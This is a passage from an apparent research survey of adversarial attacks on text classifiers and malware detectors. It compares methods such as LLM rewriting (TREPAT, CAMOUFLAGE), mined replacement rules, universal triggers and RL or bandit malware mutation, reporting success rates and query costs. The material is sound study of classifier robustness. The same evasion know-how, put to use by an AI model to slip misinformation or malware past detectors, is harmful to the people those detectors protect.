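| BERT-ATTACK | 72%, 106 queries | 83%, 185 | 90%, 1,010 | 62%, 1,390 |
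| TextFooler | 72%, 86 | 70%, 157 | 77%, 1,030 | 46%, 1,420 |
| DeepWordBug | 26%, 105 | 31%, 175 | 33%, 1,180 | 19%, 1,240 |
| Genetic algorithm | 84%, 1,060 | 77%, 1,100 | 81%, 2,150 | 53%, 4,920 |

On propaganda sentences, DeepWordBug and BERT-ATTACK need the same number of queries per success, although DeepWordBug uses 27 queries per sentence and BERT-ATTACK uses 76. The number of queries depends much more on the length of the text than on the choice between greedy attacks. The news articles and threads take up to 16 times as many queries as the single sentences.

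SCPN, one of the attacks in BODEGA, is a form of blind sampling that paraphrases the whole text without using the classifier's output. It changed the decision on 82% of news articles with only 12 queries each. But its paraphrases kept almost none of the original meaning, with a meaning rating of 0.09, so its BODEGA score was 0.00.

Larger classifiers were more accurate but not reliably harder to fool. On the fact-checking task, the best attack on Gemma 7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, scored 27% higher than the best attack on the much smaller BERT.

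### Searching with only 50 queries

Most of these attacks would be impractical on a social network that limits how often a user can post. *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (Przybyła, McGill and Saggion, 2024) cites estimates of 10 to 100 posts a day and allows 50 queries per text. The news articles average 709 words, so an attack that ranks words by deleting each one in turn uses all 50 queries before it tries a substitute.

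Their attack, TREPAT, uses a language model to propose changes. It splits the text into fragments and prompts the model to rephrase each one, for example in a more informal style. It then breaks each rephrasing into separate replacements, such as "is resulting in" to "has caused", and uses beam search to find a combination that fools the classifier. A simpler version submits the rephrasings whole. The table gives success rates and average queries against BERT, including failed attempts.

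| Attack | Propaganda | Fact checking | News | Rumours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-ATTACK | 35%, 40 queries | 31%, 47 | 0%, 50 | 5%, 49 |
| BERT-ATTACK, words in random order | 35%, 36 | 17%, 45 | 11%, 46 | 6%, 48 |
| TREPAT, separate replacements | 39%, 28 | 44%, 34 | 19%, 44 | 14%, 45 |
| TREPAT, whole rephrasings | 56%, 26 | 64%, 25 | 30%, 38 | 17%, 45 |

BERT-ATTACK did better on news articles when it chose words at random, because ranking them had used up all the queries it needed to test substitutes. TREPAT did better still, because one rephrasing can change several words and takes only a single query to test.

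BODEGA's score partly hides this advantage. On propaganda, whole rephrasings fooled BERT far more often than BERT-ATTACK did, but scored only 0.16 to BERT-ATTACK's 0.23. The rephrasings kept less of the meaning according to BLEURT, and the character measure penalised them further for using different letters, as even a faithful paraphrase must.

### An attacker that remembers

All the searches so far start afresh on every text. XARELLO, a 2024 attack that uses BODEGA's data, is first trained on the target classifier. *CAMOUFLAGE* (Bethany and Chiang, 2025) describes it as using RL to tune a language model to one classifier's weaknesses, based on which earlier changes succeeded or failed. The agent can thus reuse a replacement that worked on an earlier text, much as a mined rule can be applied to many texts.

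According to the TREPAT paper, training an agent on the target classifier beforehand can greatly reduce the number of attack queries, but it may be impossible if the owner updates the classifier often. Suppose training took 200,000 queries and the agent then always succeeded on its first attack query. BERT-ATTACK needs about 106 queries per success on propaganda and 1,010 on news, so the agent would need fewer queries in total only after about 1,900 propaganda sentences or 200 news articles.

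TREPAT is harder for the agent to beat on query count. Including queries spent on failed attempts, its version with separate replacements needs about 72 queries per success on propaganda and 239 on news. To match that, a perfect agent would have to fool the classifier on about 2,800 sentences or 840 articles. However, TREPAT has lower success rates, so an attacker who needs one particular text to get through may still prefer the agent.

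RL can also train a model to rewrite an entire text. In *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (2024), Roth and colleagues rewarded a model for paraphrases that fool the classifier and still pass automatic checks. On two datasets, the model succeeded more often than it had before this training.

### Whether RL needs too many queries

Bethany and Chiang argue that reinforcement learning (RL) is unsuitable for attacking commercial fact-checking services. Some RL methods need examples of successful attacks to learn from, which the attacker doesn't have yet. More importantly, these services return only a verdict, so rewards are sparse and learning can take hundreds of thousands of queries. Commercial services charge for each query and limit how quickly users can send them.

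The objection about examples doesn't apply to XARELLO, which learns from its own attempts. The sparse-reward argument doesn't apply directly either, because XARELLO receives the classifier's scores and can learn from a change that lowers them without fooling the classifier. Bethany and Chiang's figure of hundreds of thousands is a general remark about RL, since they did not train an agent themselves. Judging by the break-even figures above, even 200,000 training queries could be worthwhile for an attacker with thousands of texts and a stable target.

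The argument is much stronger where access is limited. At 100 posts a day, one account would need five and a half years to make 200,000 queries, and the owner would surely change the classifier before then. *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* (Bethany, Choo and colleagues, 2026) adds that XARELLO can't run at all on a service that returns only a verdict.

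CAMOUFLAGE makes at most ten queries per claim and sees only the label each time. One language model rewrites the claim, and a second revises the first one's instructions after each failure. Another version never revised the instructions, which amounts to sampling from a good source of rewrites without feedback. Both versions attacked four systems that look up evidence for political claims.

| Target | Success, fixed instructions | Success, revised instructions |
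|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 14.6% | 20.0% |
| ICL | 20.1% | 30.4% |
| Verifact | 35.9% | 40.3% |
| ClaimBuster | 95.0% | 97.0% |

Most of the success came from the language model's first attempts at rewriting a claim. Learning from earlier failures added 2 to 10 points to the success rate. Bethany, Choo and colleagues report a 4.3-point margin of error for the success rates on the three newer systems, so only the gain on ICL is clearly more than noise.

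The average success rate of 47% also depends heavily on ClaimBuster, an older system that often answers that it doesn't have enough information. Bethany and Chiang count this answer as an error because the claims can be checked. Without ClaimBuster, the average is 30%. Four older attacks succeeded on at most 3.9% of claims against the newer systems, but they had to search on a substitute model because they need scores.

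### Whether the altered texts keep their meaning

An attack's success rate on text is only as reliable as the check that the correct label hasn't changed. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, asked people whether altered texts preserved the original meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and those of a genetic algorithm 2.70, both below 4 ("agree"). One successful TextFooler attack changed a "riveting" film to a "baffling" one and its "romantic ride" to a "sappy motorbike", so the classifier was arguably right to change its label.

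Morris and colleagues then gave TextFooler stricter checks. It could swap words only if their vectors had a similarity of at least 0.9, up from 0.5, and the altered text had to stay closer to the original. A grammar checker rejected texts with new errors. People now rated how well the meaning was preserved at about 4 on average, but the success rate on five datasets fell from 85–95% to 5–15%. The limit on word similarity caused most of the drop. When Morris and colleagues removed it and kept the other checks, the success rate rose to 53–87%.

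The low figures may understate the classifiers' weakness, because strict automatic checks also reject some edits that preserve the meaning. The figures also cover only single-word swaps, while a paraphrase can keep the meaning without keeping any particular word.

On film reviews in the same experiment, switching from the greedy search to the genetic algorithm raised the success rate by at most four points, while tightening the checks lowered it by about 80. With the loose checks, the greedy search succeeded 91.1% of the time with 77 queries, and the genetic algorithm 95.0% of the time with 3,226. With the strict checks, the greedy search succeeded 10.6% of the time with 27 queries, and the genetic algorithm 12.0% of the time with 4,432.

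BODEGA also reports a manual check of its automatic ratings. It covered the 20 highest-scoring texts in each task from BERT-ATTACK's attempts on the weakest classifier, and 82.5% were judged to have kept their meaning well enough. All 20 propaganda sentences passed, but only 12 of the 20 rumour threads did. In fact checking, five failed, often because the attack had changed a name or number that the claim depended on. Since these were the best texts against the easiest target, the share for ordinary successes is probably lower.

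Classifiers fared worse in the 2024 CheckThat! lab, an evaluation campaign that ran a shared task on BODEGA. Teams attacked classifiers in five tasks, the original four plus one on COVID-19 misinformation. The best entries repeatedly replaced words with candidates from a language model. One of these was BeamAttack, which Fazla, Krauter and colleagues (2025) later extended in *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*. The extended version fooled the classifier on at least 97% of the texts in every task except rumours, where it succeeded on 80% to 100%. However, it needed many queries, about twice as many as the genetic algorithm when attacking BERT on rumours.

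Human judges found that only 7% of the texts in the team's entry had kept their meaning, while 63% had changed it and 30% made no sense. This was the worst result in that round. The sampled texts were all from the fact-checking task, and 96% came from attacks on a classifier trained to resist adversarial inputs, which probably forced larger changes. But on that same combination of task and classifier, the extended BeamAttack has an automatic meaning rating of 0.84, slightly higher than the 0.82 of OpenFact, the top entry in the automatic ranking.

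How BeamAttack chooses its output may help explain the gap. It finds several versions that fool the classifier and returns the one that BLEURT rates closest in meaning to the original. BODEGA then uses BLEURT to score the result, so the search selects for BLEURT's mistakes as well as the classifier's. BeamAttack's language model also picks words that fit the context, and an antonym often fits as well as a synonym.

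Rephrasing seems to preserve meaning better than word replacement. Two linguists compared TREPAT's successful attacks with those of the strongest competing method in each case. When they had a preference, they chose TREPAT's text as closer to the original 64% of the time on propaganda and 75% on news. But these judgements are relative, so TREPAT's text could be chosen as closer even when both texts had changed the meaning.

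Bethany and Chiang chose the thresholds for their automatic checks using 200 pairs of claims that three people had judged. The checks accepted no rewrite that the judges had rejected, but some bad rewrites would probably pass on new claims, because the thresholds were fitted to these pairs. The successful rewrites also used words such as "might", "reportedly" and "potentially" more often than the originals did. Such a hedge can change the correct label. "The senator took a bribe" may be false while "The senator reportedly took a bribe" is true, so a fact checker that accepts the second claim has not been fooled.

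## Rules mined from a classifier's mistakes

A mined rule is short enough to read, whereas XARELLO stores what it has learned from earlier texts in the weights of a language model, where nobody can read it. One round of mining can supply rules for thousands of inputs.

### Frequent patterns in ten sentences

Suppose a classifier has labelled ten short film reviews as positive or negative, and somebody has checked its answers.

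| Classifier wrong | Classifier right |
|---|---|
| not a bad film | a bad film |
| not bad at all | a bad script |
| the cast is not bad | not a good film |
| a dull script | not funny |
| | a good film |
| | a good cast |

Frequent-pattern mining treats each review as a set of words and looks for words that often occur together. It keeps only patterns that reach a chosen minimum support, here 30%, or at least three of the ten reviews. Of the 13 different words, only "a", "not", "bad", "film" and "good" occur that often. A pair of words can't be more common than either word alone, so the algorithm only has to count the 10 pairs that these five words can form, instead of all 78. Four pairs reach 30%, and no set of three words does.

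The next step is to compute each pattern's confidence, which here is the share of matching reviews that the classifier got wrong.

| Pattern | Support | Errors | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 70% | 2 of 7 | 29% |
| not | 50% | 3 of 5 | 60% |
| bad | 50% | 3 of 5 | 60% |
| film | 40% | 1 of 4 | 25% |
| a + film | 40% | 1 of 4 | 25% |
| good | 30% | 0 of 3 | 0% |
| a + good | 30% | 0 of 3 | 0% |
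| a + bad | 30% | 1 of 3 | 33% |
| not + bad | 30% | 3 of 3 | 100% |

The classifier is wrong on 40% of all the reviews, but it is wrong on every review that contains both "not" and "bad". Without the support threshold, the miner would also report "dull", "the", "is", "at" and "all", which have a confidence of 100% but appear in only one review each. The three reviews that contain "not" and "bad" are still weak evidence. If a pattern that appears in three reviews had nothing to do with the errors, there would be a 1 in 30 chance that the classifier was wrong on all three. The miner also looked at nine patterns, which makes a coincidence more likely.

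This pattern describes where the classifier fails, but an attacker also needs a way to make it fail. Based on the pattern, the attacker could try replacing "good" with "not bad" in reviews that the classifier labels correctly. The attacker then has to test whether the replacement changes the classifier's label and whether the review keeps its meaning.

### Replacement rules that keep the meaning

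Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, automated the search for such replacements. Their method needs only the model's answers. They tried it on a model that answers questions about a paragraph, a model that answers multiple-choice questions about a picture, and a classifier of film reviews. It has five steps:

1. **Paraphrase until the answer changes.** Translation models turn a sentence into French and Portuguese and back, which produces many paraphrases. Each one's score is its probability divided by the probability of getting the original sentence back. If these are 0.05 and 0.20, the score is 0.25. The search queries the model with the paraphrases until the answer changes or the score falls below a minimum.
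2. **Generalise each change.** Suppose the answer changes when "What color is it?" becomes "Which color is it?". The candidate rules include "What" → "Which", "What color" → "Which color" and "What" + any noun → "Which" + the same noun.
3. **Drop rules that change the meaning.** A rule survives if at least 90% of the sentences it produces score above the minimum. "What" → "Which" fails because it also produces sentences like "Which is he doing?".
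4. **Choose a small set.** The search repeatedly adds the rule that causes the most new errors, weighted by paraphrase score. Suppose rule A changes 70 answers, rule B changes 60, of which 50 are the same as A's, and rule C changes 30 others. With equal weights, the search takes A and then C. This procedure always achieves at least 63% of the best possible total.
5. **Ask a person.** Somebody reads the chosen rules and rejects those that don't preserve the meaning.

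The rules it found are strikingly trivial. The percentages are shares of the answers that were right before the change.

| Model | Replacement | Right answers that became wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about a paragraph | "?" → "??" | 3% (202 answers) |
| | "What is" → "What's", "Who is" → "Who's" | 1% (70 answers) |
| Questions about a picture | "What" + noun → "Which" + noun | 3.9% |
| | "color" → "colour" | 2.2% |
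| Film reviews | "is" → "was" | 4% |
| | "movie" → "film" | 2% |

Asked "How long is the Rhine?", the first model answered "1,230 km". With a second question mark, it answered "more than 1,050,000".

Nie (2019) points out, in a blog post that shares the paper's title, *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, that these percentages combine how often a rule applies with how often it works when it does. Each percentage is the first figure, the rule's support, multiplied by the second, its confidence. If only 2.2% of the picture questions contain "color", the "colour" rule works every time it applies. Nearly every question has a question mark, so the "??" rule fails about 97% of the time. A developer measuring how much damage a fault does needs the product, but an attacker altering one particular question needs the confidence.

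### Experts against the mined rules

Ribeiro and colleagues asked 26 people who had taken a graduate course in machine learning or language processing to write replacement rules. The experts had about 15 minutes per task, saw immediately how many errors each rule caused, and could submit up to ten rules. They then judged 20 mined rules per task, and the comparison used at most ten of the mined rules each expert accepted.

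| | Questions about a picture | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers changed by the expert's own rules | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Right answers changed by the accepted mined rules | 14.2% | 10.9% |
| Right answers changed by both together | 15.7% | 12.5% |
| Minutes spent writing rules | 16.9 | 12.9 |
| Minutes spent judging mined rules | 10.1 | 5.4 |
| Mined rules accepted, out of 20 | 8.7 | 17.3 |

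The mined rules caused three to five times as many errors as the experts' rules and took less of the experts' time. Each expert applied their own standard for preserving meaning to both sets, so the comparison is fair in that respect. But the experts had only 15 minutes, so the figures don't show what a tester could find in a week.

The last row shows why the fifth step matters. The automatic filter was supposed to pass only rules that nearly always preserve the meaning, yet the experts rejected more than half of the rules it passed for picture questions. One rejected rule turned "Where are the water bottles?" into "Where is the water bottles?". The scoring model also penalized changed prepositions too little.

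People and software also did better together in a smaller experiment on single sentences. Crowd workers had ten attempts to reword a question about a picture so that the model's answer changed but the question's meaning didn't. They succeeded in 34% of cases, and the paraphrasing software in 36%. When workers instead chose the best of the software's top five suggestions, the rate rose to 45%. On film reviews, the three rates were 25%, 26% and 33%.

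To repair the models, Ribeiro and colleagues took the rules that at least 20 experts had accepted (four for picture questions and 16 for film reviews), applied them to the training data and retrained on the enlarged set. They also applied the rules to validation examples that the models had answered correctly. The error rate on these altered examples fell from 12.6% to 1.4% for picture questions and from 12.6% to 3.4% for film reviews. Errors on ordinary validation data changed by about one percentage point, no more than retraining with a different random seed would cause. The test used the same rules as the repair, so it doesn't measure whether the models became less sensitive to other rewordings.

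The method also misses many rewordings. Its translation models tend to keep the structure of a sentence and are inaccurate on long texts. The software's successful changes to film reviews averaged 9 character edits, while people's averaged 43. One person changed "Also great directing and photography" to "Photography and directing were on point", which the method would probably not have found.

### One phrase for every input

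A replacement rule applies only to inputs that contain the right words. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) looked for phrases that cause errors when placed in front of any input. Their search starts with a filler such as "the the the" and uses the gradient, averaged over a batch of inputs, to estimate which replacement for each word would push the model furthest towards the wrong answer. Finding the phrase requires full access to a model, but anyone can use it afterwards without any access.

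One target was a task in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. For pairs where the second sentence follows from the first, adding the word "nobody" to the start of the second cut one model's accuracy from 89.5% to 0.03%. On a model that the search had not used, accuracy fell from 90.9% to 0.5%.

"Nobody" is a questionable trigger, because a reader might take it as a denial. For film reviews, Wallace and colleagues avoided this problem by excluding words that express an opinion. The resulting phrase, "zoning tapping fiennes", is nonsense and doesn't change the review's verdict. It cut the classifier's accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%.

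*Universal Adversarial Triggers* (Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of finding three-word phrases. Without a phrase, the classifier got 91.0% of the positive reviews right.

| How they found the phrase | Phrase | Accuracy on positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | sucks lifeless lifeless | 8.6% |
| Random sampling, keeping the phrase with the worst effect | pointless sooooo lifeless | 11.3% |
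| Most frequent telling words in negative training reviews | bad, much, characters | 38.1% |

Random sampling did almost as well as the gradient search, and counting words was much less effective. But these phrases express opinions. A glowing review that opens with "sucks lifeless lifeless" is no longer clearly positive, so a classifier that changes its label may be right. The paper's own method makes this problem worse because it looks for more natural phrases. It produced "irredeemably disgusting garbage" and cut accuracy to as low as 4%.

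Wallace and colleagues also found that their triggers for sentence pairs match known biases in the training data. If a model learns such biases, rule mining might find the model's weak points from the training data alone.

### Mining the training data

In his bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Finding Shortcuts to a black-box model using Frequent Sequence Mining*, Smit (2023) looked for word sequences that predict the output of ExPred, a fact-checking model that reads a claim and some evidence and labels the claim "supported" or "refuted". ExPred's training set has about 98,000 claims, of which 73% are supported. Smit separated the supported claims from the refuted ones, mined frequent word sequences in each group and discarded those found in both. He then checked how often ExPred gave the label that each remaining sequence predicted.

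To use the rules as attacks, Smit replaced each phrase with one that means roughly the opposite, kept the evidence unchanged and counted how often the label changed. The table shows five of his ten strongest rules.

| Phrase | Predicted label | Confidence in the data | Confidence in ExPred's answers | Replacement | "Success" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| is not a | refuted | 100% | 100% | is also a | 74% |
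| does not have | refuted | 100% | 85% | does have | 83% |
| is exclusively | refuted | 100% | 99% | is | 60% |
| has yet to | refuted | 100% | 100% | has acted | 90% |
| There is a | supported | 100% | 90% | There is not a | 89% |

The success rates don't show that the attacks fooled ExPred. The claim "Paris Hilton is not a recording artist" is false according to the evidence. Changing "is not a" to "is also a" makes it true, so a good fact checker has to change its answer from "refuted" to "supported". Smit writes in his description of the method that reversing the meaning should change the label. But his success rate counts the change as an error, so attacks on a perfect fact checker could have a 100% success rate.

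The real errors may be among the "failures", such as the 26% of claims that kept their label after "is not a" became "is also a". But another replacement turns "was incapable of" into "was nominated for", which produces a new claim that the evidence may not settle. To be sure which predictions are errors, somebody would have to work out the right label for every altered claim.

The high confidence values are also weaker evidence than they seem. Smit kept only phrases that were frequent under one label and not the other, then picked the strongest, so the selection itself produces values near 100% in the data. ExPred's answers would correlate with these phrases even if it ignored them, because if every claim containing "is not a" is false, a model that checks the evidence carefully will also label nearly all of them "refuted".

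A better test would add the phrase without changing the truth of the claim. "It is not a secret that Paris Hilton is a recording artist" contains "is not a" but is still true. If ExPred called many such claims refuted, it would be relying on the phrase as a shortcut.

In *Truth over Tricks*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran a test closer to this on seven misinformation detectors and 16 datasets. They made a surface feature predict the label in training, then reversed that link in testing. For example, false stories might be mostly negative in tone in training and mostly positive in testing. In one version, a language model rewrote the texts to add the feature. Human judges found that about 91% of the rewrites they checked were still as true or false as the originals.

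| Feature added | BERT | DeBERTa | Prompted Mistral | Prompted Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.1% | 80.2% | 53.9% | 58.8% |
| Positive or negative sentiment | 9.1% | 19.2% | 51.9% | 52.6% |
| Formal or informal tone | 8.8% | 6.7% | 54.3% | 56.4% |
| Simple or complex words | 7.0% | 6.4% | 54.3% | 56.9% |

Guessing between two labels would give about 50% accuracy, so an accuracy of 7% means the trained detectors followed the feature almost every time, even when it gave the wrong label. The two prompted language models weren't trained on these datasets, so they couldn't learn the reversed connection, but they were not much better than guessing to begin with.

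These experiments show that detectors will learn a shortcut if the training data contains a strong one. Ordinary data may contain weaker ones. In Pheme, a collection of rumours, Wan and colleagues found that true and false items had similar sentiment, style and topics. When they selected existing texts instead of rewriting them, reversing the connection between style and label cut DeBERTa's accuracy from 97.8% to 14.1% on one dataset but made no difference on several others.

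### Describing the errors

Mining the classifier's errors avoids having to guess which patterns in the training data it uses. But ordinary pattern mining returns far too many patterns, most of them variations on each other. *Label-Descriptive Patterns and Their Application to Characterizing Classification Errors* (Hedderich, Fischer and colleagues, 2021) introduces PREMISE, an algorithm designed to find a short list without repetition.

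PREMISE looks for patterns that shorten the description of the data. In the toy example, there are 120 ways to choose three reviews out of ten, so stating which three contain "not" and "bad" takes log₂ 120 ≈ 6.9 bits. If we already know which four reviews were errors, and that all three are among them, only four possibilities remain, and stating the right one takes 2 bits. For "film", knowing the errors saves much less, from 7.7 bits to 6.3. Naming a pattern also takes bits, so PREMISE adds one only if the total description gets shorter. A second pattern that describes the same errors saves too little to be added.

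PREMISE also applies a significance test, keeping a pattern only if the probability that chance alone would produce it is below 1%. For "not" + "bad", that probability is 1 in 30, so the pattern would fail the test until the miner had processed more reviews. Patterns may include alternatives, such as "what" together with one of "color", "colors" or "colour".

Hedderich and colleagues applied PREMISE to a model that answers questions about pictures, the same one Ribeiro and colleagues had tested. The patterns linked to wrong answers included "how many", "what color" and "on top of", which suggests that the model has trouble with counting, colours and positions. Other patterns occurred mostly with right answers and exposed faults in the dataset. For example, the answer to questions about who took the photo is nearly always "photographer", so the model can get them right without using the picture.

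The second test of PREMISE used a model that finds names of people, places and organisations in text. The model's F1 score, a combined measure of missed and false detections, was 0.93 on the kind of news text it was trained on but only 0.61 on a broader collection. PREMISE summarised the errors in 190 patterns within a few hours. Anchors, a method that explains one decision at a time by querying the model with many variations of the input, took several days and returned 4,100 patterns.

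To check whether the 190 patterns were useful, Hedderich and colleagues picked five training sentences containing each of the top 50. Fine-tuning the model on these sentences raised its score to 0.67 on average, compared with 0.62 for randomly chosen sentences. Part of the gain may come from learning the new collection's labelling conventions, because some of the patterns reflect differences in those conventions. Others, such as "God" and "Jesus", come from Bible passages that nobody had labelled. The same team released PREMISE as a software library in *Understanding and Mitigating Classification Errors Through Interpretable Token Patterns* (2023).

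Word patterns may miss much of what newer classifiers respond to. *J-Miner* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) extracts rules from language models fine-tuned as classifiers. It translates the model's internal activity into words from the model's vocabulary and records which are active for each input. It then picks the words whose activity differs most between the two labels and fits a rule to them. For the review "the 1st twilight is soooo bad", the active words include "bad" and "worse", but also "amazing", which comes from the model's activity at "soooo". The rule adds up a positive or negative weight for each active word, and the total here is negative.

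A rule's fidelity is the share of inputs on which it gives the same answer as the classifier, right or wrong. The figures are averages over six tasks with two labels each.

| Rule | Fidelity |
|---|---|
| Always the classifier's most common label | 54% |
| 16 words that literally occur in the text | 71.7% |
| 1 internal word | 76.7% |
| And/or formula with at most five terms | 86.0% |
| 16 internal words with weights | 88.8% |

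On average, a single internal word does better than 16 literal ones. When an internal word was active, the same word appeared in the text less than 10% of the time, so a short list of literal words can explain only some of such a classifier's behaviour. Spam is an exception, with literal words reaching 92.3% and internal words 98.3%.

A high-fidelity rule may not explain a classifier's errors. The 16-word rules differ from the classifiers on 11% of inputs, while the classifiers are wrong on only 8%. On 281 inputs that the classifiers got wrong, the rules gave the same wrong answer 66% of the time, compared with 51% for literal words.

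Gao and colleagues also checked whether the rules predict the effect of changing a text. Deleting the words where an important internal word was active moved the classifier's score in the predicted direction about 12 percentage points more often than deleting the same number of words at random. In one comment that the classifier had labeled toxic, deleting "dark" and "shameless" changed the label, while deleting "won" and "best" didn't. Deleting an insult can also change the correct label, so this tests the rule but doesn't show a successful attack. An outside attacker couldn't use J-Miner, because it has to read the classifier's internal activity.

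### What mining costs in queries

Rule mining, like training an RL agent, uses most of its queries before the first attack. Mining the training data takes no queries until the miner tests the rules, but the miner needs access to that data. PREMISE needs the classifier's answer for each input, about 16,000 sentences in the test on names, and somebody must also supply the correct answers.

Mining replacement rules takes more queries because each input has many paraphrases. Ribeiro and colleagues don't report the total number of queries. If the 202 changed answers are 3% of the correctly answered paragraph questions they mined, there were about 6,700 such questions. With 20 paraphrases for each, the first step alone would take about 134,000 queries, and testing the candidate rules would add more.

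Using a finished rule takes one query, or none if the attacker sends the altered input without testing it first. But the rules often fail. Adding a second question mark works 3% of the time, so it takes about 33 attempts per error. A set of ten rules that changes 14.2% of answers needs at most ten attempts per question, or about 70 per error, and fewer if the attacker skips rules that don't apply.

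Even ten rules leave about 86% of the answers unchanged, so they are of little use to an attacker who needs one particular message to get through. The trigger "nobody", by contrast, worked on nearly every pair where the second sentence followed from the first.

### Whether people read the patterns correctly

The case for mining errors depends partly on whether people draw the right conclusions from what the miner finds. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested this with images. They used two algorithms, Domino and PlaneSpot, that find groups of similar-looking photographs on which a model makes many errors. Fifteen computer science students looked at 20 photographs from each group and described the kind of image the model seemed to handle badly. For comparison, some groups were random samples of the model's errors.

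The researchers then collected new photographs that fitted each description. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on those photographs was at least 20 percentage points below its overall accuracy on that type of object. They found enough photographs to check 136 of the 180 descriptions.

| Source of the photographs | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% |
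| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Domino | 73% |
| All | 51% |

Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. Descriptions that fit the photographs well were no more likely to be correct than average. When at least 15 of the 20 photographs matched, 60% of the descriptions were correct, compared with 61% for all Domino and PlaneSpot groups. The three people who viewed each group all gave the same description for only 25% of the groups, and gave three different descriptions for 30%.

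Johnson and colleagues suspect that the algorithms mislead people by selecting for errors. Suppose a model misses 30% of stop signs whatever the weather. An algorithm that collects missed stop signs in snow will produce a convincing set of snowy failures, although snow makes no difference. The viewer never sees the snowy signs that the model got right.

This objection is weaker for mined text rules. Confidence avoids this selection problem because it counts all the inputs that contain a pattern, including those the classifier got right. A replacement rule such as "?" → "??" can also be tested without interpreting it, and the experts only had to judge whether it preserved the meaning. PREMISE's fine-tuning test didn't depend on anyone's interpretation of the patterns either.

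The objection still applies when people try to explain a pattern. The words "how many" do appear in the questions, but "the model can't count" is an explanation that could be wrong. The questions might instead be hard because their pictures are crowded. Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether experts could approve rules, and Hedderich and colleagues relied on case studies and fine-tuning. Unlike Johnson and colleagues, neither team asked people to explain a model's errors from mined patterns and then checked the explanations on new data.

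Johnson and colleagues suggest letting people test their explanations straight away and showing them examples that might contradict what they believe. Several participants had asked to see more images for this purpose. To test the counting explanation, a developer could ask "how many" about pictures with one or two objects on a plain background. If the model gets those right, its trouble is probably with crowded pictures.

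## Malware detectors and other targets where changes must keep the input working

A reader can usually understand a clumsy sentence, but changing a single byte can stop a program file from running. Malware that gets past a detector but no longer runs is useless to the attacker. Network traffic must also follow its protocols, and the entries in a database record must be consistent with each other. If a loan record lists a 25-year-old borrower with 30 years of work experience, a simple consistency check can reject it before it reaches the classifier.

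These limits rule out many of the methods that work on images. A gradient shows how to change the features, which are the numbers the classifier computes from a file, but there may be no working file with the new features. Researchers therefore usually write a list of operations that should keep the input working, and the search chooses among them. They usually limit the number of operations or queries instead of the distance between the original and changed inputs.

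*REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026), a study of Android malware, uses four conditions from earlier work for changes to a program. An attacker must be able to make the change in practice, the program must behave as before, the result must look plausible to a person who inspects it, and the change must survive any clean-up before classification.

Random choice is much harder to beat when the list of operations is short. Suppose one of ten operations fools the detector on a given file. Ten random picks will include that operation 65% of the time, so even a perfect agent could raise the success rate only from 65% to 100%.

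### An agent against random choice

In *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning*, Anderson, Kharkar and colleagues (2018) attacked a detector of malicious Windows programs. The detector was a set of decision trees trained on 100,000 files. The attack used only the detector's labels. At each step, the agent received 2,350 numbers describing the file and chose an operation to apply to it. It earned a reward of 10 if the detector then labelled the file harmless, and nothing otherwise.

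Anderson and colleagues trained a separate agent on each of four malware collections, with 50,000 operations per agent. They tested each agent on 200 unseen files, allowing up to ten operations per file, and compared it with choosing operations at random from the same list. The success rates exclude files that the detector missed before any change.

| Collection | Success, agent | Success, random | Median operations per success, agent | Median operations per success, random |
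|---|---|---|---|---|
| General mix | 24% | 23% | 2 | 2 |
| Ransomware | 12% | 9% | 1 | 1.5 |
| Virut | 10% | 9% | 4 | 5.5 |
| BrowseFox adware | 19% | 18% | 1.5 | 2.5 |

The agent's lead is too small to distinguish from chance. With 200 files, the standard error of the difference on ransomware is about three percentage points, as large as the difference itself. The agent also had access to the same features as the detector, an advantage that a real attacker might lack.

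On every collection except ransomware, the agent and random choice relied mainly on the same operation, so both found the same weakness. The agent needed fewer operations than random choice to exploit it on Virut and BrowseFox, but not on the general mix.

Even if the agent's lead on ransomware is real, it hardly justifies the training. Each failed file uses ten queries, so random choice uses about 101 queries on failed files for every success, and the agent about 73. At 28 fewer queries per success, the agent would need roughly 1,800 successes to offset its 50,000 training queries. That would take about 15,000 files, and the whole ransomware collection had 2,600.

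### Operations as slot machines

Song, Li and colleagues (2020), in *MAB-MALWARE*, ran the same tool on 5,000 files against two public detectors. Its agent again did no better than random choice. They attribute this to the huge number of possible sequences of operations and to the way the agent assigns credit. Usually only one or two operations in a successful sequence mattered, but the agent learned from the reward as if all of them had.

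Their own method differs in three ways:

- It treats the operations as independent and ignores their order.
- After a success, it removes each operation in turn and checks whether the file still gets through. Only the operations that mattered receive credit.
- Some operations insert content into the file. If the content helped, the method saves it and can reuse it on other files.

This turns the search into a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a row of slot machines with unknown payout rates. A gambler must divide a limited number of plays between the machine that has paid best so far and others that may turn out to be better. Here each "arm" is one operation, together with any saved content.

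Song and colleagues choose the next arm by Thompson sampling. For an arm with s successes and f failures, the plausible success rates follow a beta distribution with parameters s + 1 and f + 1, whose average is (s + 1)/(s + f + 2). The method draws one random rate from each arm's distribution and plays the arm with the highest draw.

Suppose arm A has had three successes and one failure, so its average is 4/6, or 67%. Arm B is new, so every rate from 0 to 100% is equally plausible. The chance of choosing B depends on its results so far.

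| B's record | Chance that B's draw beats A's |
|---|---|
| Untried | 33% |
| One failure | 14% |
| Two failures | 7% |
| One success | 52% |

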